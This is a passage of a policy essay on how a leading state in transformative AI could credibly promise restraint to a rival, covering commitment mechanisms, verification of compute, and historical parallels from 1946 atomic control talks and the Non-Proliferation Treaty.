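| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets held by a third party | The assets may be worth too little |

Their formal model shows why a leader cannot signal restraint through a sunk cost. The laggard does not know whether the leader is restrained or aggressive, and must decide whether to start a preventive war before the leader gains its advantage. An aggressive leader has even more to gain from avoiding that war than a restrained one, because it expects to dominate afterwards. It will therefore match whatever a restrained leader would spend, so the laggard learns nothing from the spending. Money already spent also does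 not affect the leader's later decision about whether to attack.

A penalty for breaking the promise can deter an aggressive leader from attacking, but only if it is at least as large as what the leader would gain. If domination were worth 100 to such a leader, a penalty of 60 would still leave it 40 better off if it attacked. The penalty can work without revealing what kind of leader the laggard faces, because a large enough penalty deters even an aggressive one.

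Concern for its reputation alone is unlikely to make the leader keep its promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country gained from it. Other governments normally punish a breach by refusing to cooperate later, which matters little to a state that no longer needs them. Stafford and Trager's sharing deal has a similar weakness, since its only punishment is a return to a race that the leader may already have won.

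### Taking the option away

The alternative is to make trampling difficult or impossible. Patell and Guest call such measures "foreclosure guarantees". A leader might build AI systems that lack the most threatening abilities, or that refuse to use them even when an operator asks. Both are hard to do reliably. A system useful for general scientific research could help invent a weapon that works without the system, and a system that refuses to help with an attack might still help build a successor that would help. The laggard would also need a way to verify that the leader had no secret systems elsewhere.

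The United States could begin with less ambitious steps. Its AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand more say over the use of force. Patell and Guest point out that this would need careful drafting, because one earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict partly as a combat operation lasting more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might end much sooner and involve no soldiers. Congress could also close exceptions that let a president delay telling most of its members about covert action.

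Each step would make the promise a little harder to break, and several together might reassure a rival that was only moderately afraid. Some could also cause alarm. If the Pentagon announced new rules for weapons designed by powerful AI, foreign governments might conclude that it expected to have such weapons soon.

### Escrow, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also sketch three stronger mechanisms, which they consider speculative and far outside what Washington would accept today. One is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable to the leader and returns it only if the leader keeps its promise. Computer chips are a promising candidate. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked its rival.

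Keeping the leader's chips abroad solves one difficulty with escrow, which is when to return the assets. If the leader got them back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack. But it could use chips abroad indefinitely, so they would not need a return date. It is still unclear how many chips would be enough to hold the leader to its promise. A stake that looks enormous now could be trivial to a country enriched by powerful AI. A leader strong enough to defeat its rival might also be able to recover the chips by force, so the host would need to destroy them before the leader could capture them.

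An "active shield" is a weapon that works only in defence. It might fire only after detecting an attack, or disable itself on entering a rival's territory. The territorial rule is easier to implement because it depends only on the weapon's location, while the other depends on detecting an attack correctly, which both sides would have an incentive to manipulate. The leader could also keep ordinary weapons, so active shields would reassure a rival only if they made up a large part of the leader's arsenal.

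If the leader struck first, automatic degradation would lock or destroy its own important assets, such as the power supply to military data centres. Patell and Guest compare this to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint of serious non-compliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The comparison covers only the form of the rule, because Iran was a much weaker state facing penalties from others, while here the strongest state would have to build a penalty against itself and leave it in place as its power grew.

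### Why doubt makes the promise easier

Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint would be very difficult if a rival felt sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. Great political effort and technical breakthroughs might still make restraint credible. They are more hopeful if the rival is unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get it, or what the United States would do with it.

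Measures too weak to reassure a laggard that is certain the leader will gain a decisive advantage could easily satisfy one that has doubts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laggard would lose 100 if it were trampled and 30 if it fought a preventive war. It prefers war if it thinks the chance of being trampled is above 30%. If it is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage, it will hold back only if it thinks the leader is less than 30% likely to abuse that advantage. But if it thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, an 80% chance that the leader will get it, the combined chance is 40%. The laggard will then hold back unless it thinks the leader is more than 75% likely to abuse its position.

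Evidence of rapid progress would push the second laggard towards the position of the first, so the leader has an interest in making its commitments early, while doubts about that progress still help reassure its rival. But the leader is also most likely to think commitments unnecessary at that stage.

The promise may not have to last forever. If the laggard expects to catch up, the leader only has to convince the laggard that it will be safe until then. The leader could shorten that wait by sharing discoveries after the breakthrough as well as before it, but Stafford and Trager's bargain does not provide for sharing after the breakthrough.

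## Whether cheating can be detected

A state that keeps its side of a bargain also needs to know whether its rival is doing the same. This problem dominated the talks of 1945–46, when the United States, then the only state with the atomic bomb, offered the Soviet Union a share in atomic energy. This is the clearest case of a sole possessor making such an offer. The two governments never agreed on who should give something up first, or on how each could check that the other had done so.

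### Stimson's proposal

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wanted to start with trust. In July 1945 he asked President Truman whether it would be safe to share the bomb with a police state. By 11 September he had decided that demanding internal changes in the Soviet Union would only cause resentment. His *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945) proposed talking to the British and then approaching Moscow directly. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would also impound its existing bombs if all three promised never to use one without the others' consent. They might then share the commercial benefits of atomic energy.

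Stimson admitted that his plan was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might help Moscow get the bomb a little sooner. But he thought the Soviets would get it anyway in four to twenty years, and that their attitude when they did mattered more than the date. He thought negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would only make them distrustful and work harder. Robert Patterson supported the plan in the *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*.

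Stimson did not discuss inspection in his memorandum. Impounding the bombs would have limited the damage from misplaced trust, since the United States would have kept them and its factories and experts. But it would have had no reliable way to learn that it needed the bombs again.

### Why inspectors alone were not enough

In January 1946 the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to study safeguards on atomic energy. The committee's five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, wrote *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. They first looked for an inspection system that could enforce a ban on atomic weapons, and concluded that inspection alone could not enforce one.

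Cheating was hard to detect mainly because making fuel for power stations and making bombs involve much of the same work. An inspector would have to judge what a plant's owners intended to do with its output. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that watching a single uranium enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The inspectors would need to know as much as the people running the plant, but few capable scientists would want to spend their careers looking for evidence of bad faith.

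They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority take over the dangerous work from governments. It would control uranium and thorium ores and run every plant that could produce bomb material, leaving safer uses to individual countries. Cheating would be much easier to recognise, because any enrichment plant run by a country would be illegal, whatever its purpose.

The Authority would spread its plants around the world so that a country that seized the ones on its own soil would gain no lasting advantage. Barnard and colleagues thought it would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect the outcome of a war. The seizure would be an obvious warning, and other countries could use that time to respond.

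The United States would share its knowledge in stages and reveal how to build the bomb last. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save up to a year for a country that could build atomic weapons within five years. The report set no date for the United States to stop making bombs and left most of the timetable to negotiation. The consultants argued that the order of the steps would affect whether countries accepted the plan, but not whether it would work once accepted.

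### Who would go first

Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the idea of an international authority but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

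Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order five days later. A cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), summarises his draft treaty, under which countries would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy their stocks within three months. A committee would meanwhile work on methods of control and sanctions. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, reports that Gromyko also rejected any weakening of the veto.

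| Proposal | When the United States gives up its bombs | How others learn of cheating | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stimson | Impounds them once the three powers agree | Not specified | Not specified |
| Acheson–Lilienthal | At a stage to be negotiated | Dangerous work outside the Authority is itself a violation | Other countries respond as they see fit |
| Baruch | After controls are working | As above | Penalties that no country can veto |
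| Soviet Union | Within three months of the treaty | A committee proposes methods later | Sanctions, with the veto intact |

The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have placed its uranium and any bomb programme under international control while the United States still had bombs. If the United States had then found fault with the controls, it could have kept its bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could confirm that the Soviet Union was not building its own. The Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy, so it would only have promised not to build any.

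Smaller steps might have divided the risk more evenly. In July 1946, Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace urged Truman to negotiate a treaty that set out a definite sequence of events. In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence* (1946), Wallace warned that continued bomb production, atomic tests and new air bases made American talk of peace look insincere, and he asked how Americans would feel if only the Russians had the bomb. Truman asked him to resign soon afterward.

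At the end of December 1946, ten of the twelve members of the UN commission approved a report based largely on the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, and the talks continued until November 1949. By then, the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb.

### Did either side want a deal?

In *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, Chace (1996) thinks the United States and the Soviet Union might well have reached an agreement if Truman had followed Stimson and Acheson's approach. The historian David Holloway is more doubtful in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which examines cables from late 1946 between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov.

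The cables show that the Soviet position on inspection changed. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. On 7 November Molotov suggested proposing special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved two days later. But Holloway does not think this shows that the Soviets wanted an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and he wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its atomic monopoly. A reasonable-sounding alternative would help with that even if nobody accepted it. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

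Similar doubts apply to Washington. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that Truman refused to give up American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own. Baruch had little room to compromise, because he had assured the Senate in writing that he would disclose nothing without safeguards. OSTI's *International Control*, a US Energy Department history, says Washington saw the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe while American forces were going home. Wu criticises the American side for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviets needed.

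Holloway's evidence about Stalin is stronger than the case for a missed opportunity, because the Soviet programme was under way before Stimson wrote his memorandum. But the cables date from more than a year later, after Baruch had made his terms public, so they cannot show how Stalin would have answered a private offer in September 1945. The episode is therefore poor evidence that better inspection would have saved the deal, and better evidence that leading and trailing states will want the steps of a deal taken in opposite orders, even when both say they want the same result.

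### When inspection gives away too much

Gromyko told the UN commission that the Americans had greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the 1946 newspaper report *Atomic Energy Control*. A government that planned to cheat would say this, but so might one that planned to comply and wanted to protect other secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that arms control is so rare partly because the transparency needed to show that each side is complying can also reveal secrets that make a state easier to attack.

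Suppose, with invented numbers, that an arms agreement is worth 10 to a state, before subtracting the harm from what inspectors might learn. Light inspection reveals secrets worth 2 but catches only one cheat in ten, so the state's rival won't trust it. Thorough inspection catches nine in ten but reveals where the state's missiles are, a loss of 15. Both governments might want the agreement and still find no level of inspection they could both accept. They could sign only if some intermediate level caught enough cheats for the rival to trust it and revealed secrets worth less than 10.

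The Soviet Union in 1946 had good reason to fear such inspection. Inspectors looking for hidden atomic plants would have had to travel widely through its mines and factories, and what they saw could have helped American planners choose targets. Under Baruch's timetable, the inspections would have taken place while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. The inspections that countries later accepted under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty were less of a threat to those with no nuclear weapons to hide.

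Coe and Vaynman's argument implies that a leader should look for signs of cheating that can be observed without exposing anything else. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan was meant to do this by making the existence of a national plant a violation in itself. Inspectors would still have needed access to a great deal of territory to look for the plants.

### Research in secret

For some parameter values, Stafford and Trager's bargain can survive even if the laggard is able to do research in secret.

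Secrecy makes cheating more tempting because the laggard can keep receiving the leader's discoveries while doing its own research. In the main example, a laggard two discoveries behind wins an open race 24% of the time. If the leader never noticed the laggard's research, the laggard would win about 36% of the time, because the discoveries the leader shared would keep it from falling more than two behind. This laggard would lose 2.2 points by breaking the deal openly but gain about 10.6 by breaking it secretly.

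The leader would need a roughly 46% chance of detecting secret research in each period, before sharing its next discovery, to deter such research at this gap. If it detected the research only afterwards, it would already have shared the discovery without getting restraint in return.

A deal can hold even if secret research is impossible to detect. A secret discovery gives the laggard ordinary knowledge that the leader would soon have shared, so the laggard is mostly spending on research to get the same knowledge earlier. The main reason to cheat is the chance of winning, which shrinks as the gap grows. In the main example, however, secret research stops being worthwhile only at a gap of about seven, while the leader stops sharing at three, so no gap is both large enough to deter cheating and small enough for the leader to share.

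At a gap of three, halving the value of ordinary AI knowledge (from α = 0.9 to 0.45) makes the deal hold without any inspection. The laggard would then lose about 1.6 points by doing secret research, and the leader would lose about 2.1 by withholding its discoveries. This is because the leader gives up less with each gift and the laggard has less to gain by getting the knowledge early.

### Discoveries that the leader keeps to itself

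The leader can also cheat by hiding a discovery. A laggard that receives nothing in a given month cannot tell whether the leader is hiding a discovery or hasn't made one. If the laggard resumes the race after every gap in deliveries, it will soon end a deal that the leader was honoring, but if it never does, the leader can withhold whatever it likes.

Stafford and Trager address this problem with a fixed schedule. The leader hands over a unit of knowledge on agreed dates, whether or not it has just discovered something, and the laggard treats any missed delivery as a breach. The laggard can therefore check compliance by counting deliveries, without seeing inside the leader's laboratories. They find that this arrangement can also be self-enforcing for some parameter values.

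The drawback is that the schedule no longer keeps the gap constant. In the main example, the leader has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, so it might promise to share ten units over 25 periods. It will make ten discoveries on average, but it has a 41% chance of making more. A leader that began two units ahead would then be at least three ahead, where it would prefer to stop sharing. If it made only seven or eight discoveries, the schedule would require it to hand over its newest work.

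A fixed schedule therefore suits a technology that advances steadily, or a leader that would want to share however large or small the gap. In the example, the leader would want this if ordinary AI is worth less than about 0.5 per unit. The laggard must also accept some uncertainty about how far behind it is.

### What inspectors could see of an AI programme

What inspectors need to check depends on what the two states have promised. Plan A, the proposal for a long pause in AI development, relies mostly on monitoring computing power. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited clusters.

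Chips are a good place to start because they are physical objects that few companies can make. Inspectors could compare a factory's output with the number of chips in declared data centres and ask where the rest went. Smuggling would make this harder, as would a country's growing ability to make its own chips.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic may each control the equivalent of 1.8 million B300 chips. That many B300s would draw about 2.5 gigawatts excluding cooling, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. Satellite images can show buildings and power lines on that scale, but not whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors would need records of what the chips were doing.

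Large training runs leave records because they keep thousands of linked chips busy for weeks. Smaller runs are harder to detect. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips, which together draw less than 1.5 megawatts, no more than an ordinary factory might use. An experiment that tests a new training method on a few dozen chips would be almost impossible to detect from outside.

Progress in algorithms is harder still to monitor, since a researcher can have an idea without using any chips. Such ideas also weaken limits on computing power. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, then in three years a fixed limit would allow a model that would take eight times that much computing power to train today. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and they would need to know about the new methods to choose the right level.

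In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the laggard gives up research. A promise to stop all research towards a breakthrough is harder to check than a promise not to carry out very large training runs, which is fairly easy to verify. A laggard could forgo large runs while preparing new methods to use once it broke the agreement. Asking for more access would bring back Coe and Vaynman's problem, because a rival might learn how to copy a training run from records detailed enough to prove what it was for.

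### An agreement that becomes harder to check

A government that could count every chip perfectly would still not know how long it had to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a leader and a follower that agree to pause work on more capable AI while continuing safety research. The follower starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work while the leader stayed paused, it would need 12 months to catch up, because 81% of its initial progress comes from the leader's ideas and it runs out of these ideas as it closes the gap.

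While both sides comply with the pause, the gap in capability stays the same but the number of chips grows. In the model, each country's computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, which doubles its research capacity every year. A follower that waits before cheating therefore has more chips to use. It would need 8.6 months to catch up if it started cheating one year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it started after two years.

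An agreement can end when cheating is hard to detect, because cheating can then be worth more than restraint. In the paper's example, a country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from successful cheating and 1.0 from an open race. If the other side catches a cheat in time, it restarts its own programme and the race begins. If the probability of being caught in time is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, which is less than restraint once p exceeds about 32%.

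Inspectors with less time must detect breaches faster to keep the same 32% chance of catching one. At the start, they must be able to uncover a breach in 31 months on average, but after two years they must be able to do so in 15. Each country gains only 1.5 more from restraint than from racing, so it will reject monitoring whose burden exceeds that gain.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | What remains of the gain of 1.5 |
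|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain runs out at month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. From then on, both countries would rather race than pay for enough inspection to make cheating unattractive. By comparison, Plan A's pause is meant to last five years.

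The date depends heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts at least until month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement cannot begin. The limit falls to month 10.9 if either the leader takes two months to restart its programme after finding a breach or computing power doubles every three months instead of six. The result for faster doubling suggests that any pause should include a cap on new chips, which are also among the easiest things to count.

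Rivals with similar computing power have even less time. A follower that had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would pay for at the original price. A follower that depends on the leader's ideas is a safer partner than one that advances by its own efforts, because its progress slows as it catches up. Stafford and Trager's bargain would create this safer kind of follower, provided that the follower really has stopped its own research.

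### Adding safety research to the agreement

The agreement can also cover safety research. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that the follower normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the two countries agreed that the follower would match the leader's safety research, and verified this, the chance of a catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause would fall from 2.3% to 1.6%.

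That is a cut of about a third. The same cut to the larger risk assumed in the game raises the value of restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating slightly less tempting and both countries willing to pay slightly more for monitoring, and it moves the limit from month 18.9 to month 25.5. The follower can still catch up just as quickly, but each side has more to lose by ending the agreement. The benefit disappears if checking the safety programme raises the price of monitoring by more than 27%.

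This gives a leader a reason to share safety methods that does not depend on gratitude or a separate promise. The reason holds in the model because safety knowledge does not speed up either side's progress in capability. A method that also made the follower's models more capable would help it catch up sooner, and might take more months from the agreement than it added.

Sharing safety research can also help without an agreement. In one scenario, the leader pauses alone for as long as it can without losing its lead, and the follower continues its own programme even after the leader has finished. The chance of a catastrophe is then 94%, but it falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress.

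These percentages come from a scenario in which a full-speed race is very dangerous, and they are not meant as forecasts. The game assumes milder risks. With the scenario's risks, the leader in the game at first prefers to let the follower cheat, because restarting the race would be too dangerous. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement works only from then until month 10.4. The game also treats being overtaken as decisive in itself. In the scenario, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting on schedule.

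The price of monitoring in the model covers only resources such as staff and equipment. It leaves out the military and commercial secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main drawback of monitoring. In the paper's example, an agreement could not begin if accounting for those secrets raised the price by more than about three-quarters.

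## Whether shared civilian technology ends up in weapons

The 1946 plans would have barred national governments from dangerous nuclear work. In his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a looser arrangement, in which an international agency would collect nuclear material from the countries that had it and supply it to others for peaceful use. Governments would run their own reactors, and in return for help they would promise not to use that help for weapons.

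The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Eisenhower had described it as a bank of nuclear material, but it never became one because suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. Its main job became safeguards, which means keeping accounts of nuclear material and inspecting plants to check that none is missing. *Cooperative Oversight of Dangerous Technologies* treats safeguards as the precondition for international nuclear trade.

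Washington also expected to gain influence. A National Security Council report of December 1957, cited in Miller's (2017) *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, predicted that American leadership in civilian technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards. The Soviet Union similarly used fuel supplies to control its clients' programmes.

### What the treaty requires

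In the 1950s, a promise of peaceful use usually covered only the reactor or material a supplier had provided. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made the promise general. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should keep nuclear weapons from passing to states that lacked them. Those states objected that this would permanently divide the world into haves and have-nots. Stafford and Trager recount that the two superpowers began to revise the text in the second half of 1967, and that the UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968 with new guarantees about civilian technology.

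The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, which promise in Article I not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons. Article II commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them or any other nuclear explosive device. Under Article III, these states accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and inspectors must avoid hampering their economic development. Article IV affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits every party to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". Countries that can help others develop peaceful uses must do so, with particular regard for poorer regions. Article VI commits all parties to pursue negotiations on disarmament.

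Article IV sets no quantities or dates, so a treaty member that receives no reactor cannot show that any particular supplier owed it one. In the version of the race model with a fixed schedule, by contrast, the laggard can detect a breach by counting deliveries.

### Did Washington mean it as a bargain?

Stafford and Trager read the treaty as a technology-sharing bargain, comparing civilian nuclear energy to ordinary AI and the bomb to transformative AI. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* describes a similar reading, in which the nuclear powers also owe disarmament, as the prevailing interpretation. Swango (2014) rejects it, arguing that the United States had not committed itself to help states that gave up nuclear weapons and was willing to share technology with some that stayed outside the treaty.

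Stafford and Trager answer that the promise was essential to winning over the states that would have to give something up. Swango's own history supports them, because it describes both American allies and non-aligned countries refusing to join a discriminatory system unless they received something in exchange. The two accounts are compatible, since one concerns what the recipients demanded and the other what the leader intended. But Swango's evidence about outsiders still matters, because if a country could buy a reactor without joining, it gained little by accepting limits. The treaty became more like a sharing bargain once suppliers began to reserve their technology for countries that accepted limits, which happened no earlier than the late 1970s.

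Stafford and Trager also see the Goldilocks effect in the negotiations. A 1958 American intelligence estimate judged several of the objecting countries capable of building a bomb within a decade, so the nuclear powers had reason to offer them something. Most other countries were too far from a bomb to find racing attractive. India and Israel, which were close, stayed out, as the theory would predict. But West Germany and Japan were at least as capable, and they joined. Both had American protection, while India and Israel had no comparable guarantee. Security guarantees explain who signed at least as well as how close each country was to a bomb.

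Ukraine also received both kinds of inducement when it agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory. Russia supplied fuel for Ukrainian power reactors, and Russia, the United States and Britain gave assurances about Ukraine's security and borders. Stafford and Trager say civilian assistance played an important part in the outcome. Russia broke its assurances in 2014, when it seized Crimea.

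Few recipients of nuclear help were rivals of the country that gave it. Fuhrmann, in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), finds that suppliers favoured their allies, their enemies' enemies and, if they were democracies themselves, other democracies. The superpowers were rivals, but they were on the same side of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's bargain, and neither was asking the other to give up nuclear weapons. The treaty is therefore good evidence about whether offers of civilian technology can persuade weaker states to show restraint, but it is much less useful for judging whether they can persuade a leading state's main competitor.

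### India's 1974 test

In 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement gave inspectors no right to check. The reactor started up in 1960 and, like any uranium-fueled reactor, produced plutonium in its fuel as a by-product. India built a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium, using a chemical method that American scientists had made public in the 1950s.

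On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion, and so denied having broken its promise to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bans every kind of nuclear explosive for states without nuclear weapons, which would have ruled out that defence, but India had not joined the treaty.

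Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation with India after India's nuclear test. According to NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, the test also led Washington to help set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on common rules. Only months after the test, American officials were pursuing nuclear agreements with Israel and Egypt. This alarmed Congress and helped produce the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The Act required countries that wanted American nuclear exports to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves or bought elsewhere. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992.

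The United States also pressed its allies over particular sales, according to Miller. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan tried to import enrichment or reprocessing technology, saying they needed it for nuclear energy. In each case the United States at least partly blocked the export or got stricter safeguards attached.

These rules closed the loophole that India had used, but in 2008 the suppliers exempted India from the requirement for safeguards on all facilities. The United States had urged them to do so because it wanted closer relations with India. India thus gained access to the trade that treaty members had accepted restraint to get, even though it had kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty.

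### What the statistics can show

Researchers have studied whether India's experience was typical. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, collected more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to finish one, especially if they faced a security threat. The result held even for research reactors and the training of scientists. Fuhrmann argues that every form of nuclear assistance carries some risk of proliferation, and develops the argument in the book *Atomic Assistance* (2012). Fuhrmann's measure is broad, since an agreement may cover anything from a visit by scientists to the construction of a power station, and signing one does not mean that anything was delivered.

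*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) counts only "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with designing or building a weapon, large amounts of bomb-grade material, or help with enrichment and reprocessing plants. It excludes ordinary reactors, fuel supplies and scientific exchanges. China was the first country to receive sensitive assistance, in 1958, and twelve countries had received it by 2000. Three of the twelve (China, Israel and Pakistan) had the bomb by then, as did six countries that had received no sensitive assistance.

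Kroenig estimates the chance that a country without the bomb acquires it in a given year, allowing for other differences between countries. The data cover 156 countries and 5,901 country-years. Sensitive assistance raises the estimated risk by 711%, to about eight times the level without it. Among the 18 countries with weapons programmes, the increase is 338%. When Kroenig compares recipients only with countries of similar wealth, industry, alliances and rivalries, the increase exceeds 1,200%.

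The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and the main model has eight other explanatory variables. Its standard error is consistent with a risk about 2 to 28 times as high. Leaving out China, Israel or Pakistan one at a time did not change the finding. However, the classification of some countries is debatable. Kroenig says Egypt failed to get a bomb because suppliers kept turning it down, but also lists it as having received French help with reprocessing in 1980. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, after the period ends, and made it with plutonium from its own reactor, whereas Pakistan had helped it with uranium enrichment.

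Some of the sensitive transfers were also meant to arm the recipient. France built Israel a reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, gave it a weapon design and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium and a bomb design in the 1980s, and its technicians stayed until Pakistan's enrichment plant was working. These cases show that expert help speeds up a weapons programme, but not that a peaceful project turns into one.

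Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, found that countries were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they received IAEA technical help with the fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to handling used fuel. This is awkward for the treaty because the IAEA also checks for diversion to weapons. But the help was usually small in scale, so it may be more a sign of a government's interests than a cause of its weapons programme.

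### Which came first, the help or the ambition?

A government that wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian nuclear help, and this alone can make it look as if the help leads to weapons. In an invented example, 20 countries out of 100 want nuclear weapons. Civilian help goes to 16 of those 20 and to 16 of the 80 that don't want weapons. Half of the countries that want a bomb eventually build one, whether or not they were helped. Eight of the 32 recipients (25%) then build a bomb, compared with 2 of the 68 other countries (3%), so recipients are more than eight times as likely to build one even though the help had no effect.

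This is a selection problem. Controlling for wealth or rivalries reduces it but cannot remove it, because the data don't record a government's private intentions. Kroenig's estimate for countries that already had weapons programmes addresses the problem most directly, since all of them had shown some interest in a bomb. The effect in this group is about half as large, which suggests that ambition explains part of the difference and the help itself explains some of the rest.

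Selection can also make the technology look safer than it is. If suppliers refuse the countries they most distrust, the recipients will be unusually trustworthy. Fuhrmann found little sign that suppliers chose customers out of concern for non-proliferation, at least in agreements signed up to 2000.

Four critics, including Kroenig, replied to Fuhrmann's article in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Researchers also disagree about measurement. Sagan (2010) argues in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* that even sophisticated studies rely on broad measures, such as a country's industrial capacity or its experience with research reactors, when what matters is whether it has the plants to make bomb material. Kroenig, for example, measures industrial capacity by whether a country produces steel and can generate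 more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity.

### Countries with power reactors and no bomb

Miller asks a narrower question, whether a country that builds nuclear power stations becomes more likely to seek weapons. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had a power reactor operating or under construction and never pursued a bomb. They include Japan, Finland, Sweden and both Germanys, all of which had dangerous neighbours.

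Seventeen countries pursued nuclear weapons at some point after 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying electricity to a grid. Only five of them (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) began an energy programme before pursuing weapons, and only Argentina had a working power reactor when it began that pursuit. Another five, including France, South Africa and Taiwan, started building power reactors after they had started on weapons. This order is consistent with weapons ambitions sometimes leading to reactors, rather than the reverse. In Miller's yearly data from 1954 to 2000, countries with energy programmes were not significantly more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons or, if they sought them, to acquire them.

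With so few cases, a moderate effect could fail to show up as statistically significant. Miller's definition also leaves out research reactors, and India got its plutonium from one. Miller's finding is therefore easier to reconcile with Fuhrmann's and Kroenig's than it first appears. Power stations may add little to the risk even if training and research reactors add some and enrichment plants add a great deal.

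Miller argues that a nuclear power programme makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder. Foreign intelligence agencies know where to look, and other governments can cut off supplies. In 2017, 31 countries operated power reactors, but only 12 could make fuel rods for the most common type, and 11 of those 12 belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. A country may find it easier to hide weapons work without a power programme, as Iraq did in the 1980s after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor. In 1983 the CIA reported no identifiable weapons programme and thought Iraq would need a large foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor, to be able to make a bomb by the 1990s. But Iraq was secretly acquiring enrichment technology, and by the 1991 Gulf War it was probably only a few years from a crude bomb.

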